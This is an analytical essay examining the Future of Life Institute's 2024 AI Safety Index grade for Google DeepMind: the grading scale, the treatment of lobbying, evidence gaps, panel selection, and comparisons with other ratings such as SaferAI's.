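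One argument against an absolute scale is that companies and readers learn little from it about what is achievable. The highest score any company received in any domain was Anthropic's 2.83 for Current Harms, so the top third of the scale went unused. Readers know letter grades from school, where a D+ usually means that a student did much worse than others with the same material, but Google DeepMind came second of six companies. The grade is easier to defend as a judgment of how far the industry is from safety than of how hard this company tried.

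FLI also didn't apply the absolute standard consistently. It chose indicators on which the companies differed and left out precautions for which it had no conclusive evidence of a difference. It also colored some cells on the grading sheet to mark the best and worst performers. These choices make sense for a ranking but are a problem for an absolute grade, because the evidence can omit things that all six companies do well or all do badly. It isn't clear whether this raised or lowered Google DeepMind's score.

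On the scale for Safety Frameworks, even a company that was still writing its framework could get a D. Google DeepMind had published one but averaged 0.80, below the 1.0 that a D is worth. x.AI reported that it was writing a framework, which seems to meet the definition of a D, but averaged 0.35. The panel apparently treated the definitions as loose guidance, and FLI called them rough. Raising Google DeepMind's Safety Frameworks score to a D would add only 0.03 to its overall score.

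### Lobbying as transparency

The Transparency & Communication scale combines how much a company discloses, whether it warns about catastrophic risks, and whether it supports safety regulation. By FLI's wording, a company that typically opposes regulation would not qualify for a B, even if its disclosure were exemplary. FLI gave graders no guidance on how to treat a company that opposes a particular bill because it thinks the bill is badly written.

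FLI had reasonable grounds to look at lobbying. A company that publicly asks for regulation and privately works against it is misleading people about its position, and voluntary promises are worth less when the company resists making them binding. But lobbying would fit better under governance, or in a domain of its own. Someone who sees a D for transparency can't tell whether Google DeepMind hid its test results, opposed SB 1047 or ignored a survey.

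This matters less for the overall grade. Leaving out the domain raises Google DeepMind's overall score only to 1.64, still a D+. With the domain included, the company would need a domain score of 2.02 instead of 1.13 to reach a C- overall, so its lobbying would have to have lowered its domain score by nearly a whole letter grade to keep it from a C-.

### Gaps in the public record

FLI worked mostly from public documents and often found no information. Google DeepMind's entries for whistleblowing and for outside researchers' access to released models both read "No information available". FLI did not tell graders how to treat such entries. One grader could count the whistleblowing entry as a failure to protect staff, and another could leave it out of the grade.

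Penalizing a company for missing information is fair when the missing item only works if people know about it. For example, employees can't rely on a whistleblowing policy they have never heard of, although the company might have posted one internally. The penalty is less fair when the work is confidential. FLI acknowledged that the index did not capture every aspect of responsible AI development. It published only the average grade for each domain, so readers can't tell whether graders disagreed most where evidence was limited.

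The panel may also have had too little time. FLI stopped collecting evidence on November 27, 2024, then sent the panelists the grading sheets, and published the grades on December 11. This left them at most two weeks to judge six companies on 42 indicators. They knew the field well, and FLI had done most of the reading for them, which saved time but made them more dependent on its summaries.

### Who chose the panel

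FLI campaigns for stricter AI policy, and Tegmark, its president, invited the graders. FLI wrote that it had selected them for impartiality and a range of expertise, and had preferred academics and nonprofit leaders to limit conflicts of interest. That is a good reason to leave out employees of the six companies, but the preference does less to prevent bias from graders' existing opinions.

Several panelists had taken sides on questions that affected the grades. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047, which Google DeepMind opposed. Yoshua Bengio and Russell publicly supported the bill, and both had signed FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. FLI listed Musk's signature on that letter as evidence in x.AI's favor. Five of the seven panelists also work in two places, which limits the panel's variety. Bengio, David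 Krueger and Tegan Maharaj are in Montreal, and Russell and Jessica Newman are at Berkeley.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh had a tie in the other direction, having been a visiting researcher at Google and an intern at DeepMind. None of this shows that anyone graded unfairly, and it would be hard to find seven experts on AI risk who had no views on AI regulation.

The scores don't look like favoritism. x.AI had the most to gain from a panel that rewarded allies, but it got an F in four domains and a D- overall. Google DeepMind finished ahead of OpenAI, which had opposed the same bill. A panel worried about extreme risks may well have graded every company more harshly than other experts would have. This would lower the grades without changing the companies' ranking much, and FLI could have checked for this by adding a few graders skeptical of such risks.

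### Other ratings

Other groups have ranked the companies in a similar order but given them very different scores. In autumn 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the safety policies of six companies with 42 practices that the UK government had recommended. They gave two points for each practice a company met and one for each it might have met. Google DeepMind scored 75%, a C on their scale, between Anthropic's 82% and OpenAI's 74%. It lost points mainly because it had not yet published a framework for dangerous capabilities. Its score of 1.55 in FLI's index is 36% of the maximum.

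The 2023 reviewers asked whether a company had a policy on each subject, while FLI's panel asked whether its efforts would protect people. A company can do well on the first question and badly on the second, so the difference between the two results does not mean that Google DeepMind became half as safe in a year.

SaferAI's ratings are closer to FLI's, since they also cover how companies identify and limit severe risks. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported the first edition two months before the index came out. According to TIME, SaferAI rated both Google DeepMind and OpenAI "weak", while Anthropic got a "moderate" 2.2 out of 5 and x.AI got zero. These ratings support the low grade and fit the near tie between Google DeepMind and OpenAI on the three domains closest to catastrophic risk.

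By July 2025, SaferAI had rated Google DeepMind well below OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a scoring table published with that month's edition of the index, shows part of the difference. Google DeepMind scored 17% for identifying risks, and OpenAI scored 27%. For open-ended searches for unknown risks, Google DeepMind scored 0% and OpenAI 3%. Unlike the 2024 index, the table gives every criterion a fixed weight, so readers who disagree with the weights can change them and recalculate the scores.

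FLI's index and SaferAI's ratings are not fully independent. FLI named SaferAI's ratings among the projects that inspired its first index, and included SaferAI's framework grades in the second. Both projects also depend heavily on what companies publish, so their agreement is better evidence about Google DeepMind's public commitments than about its internal practices.
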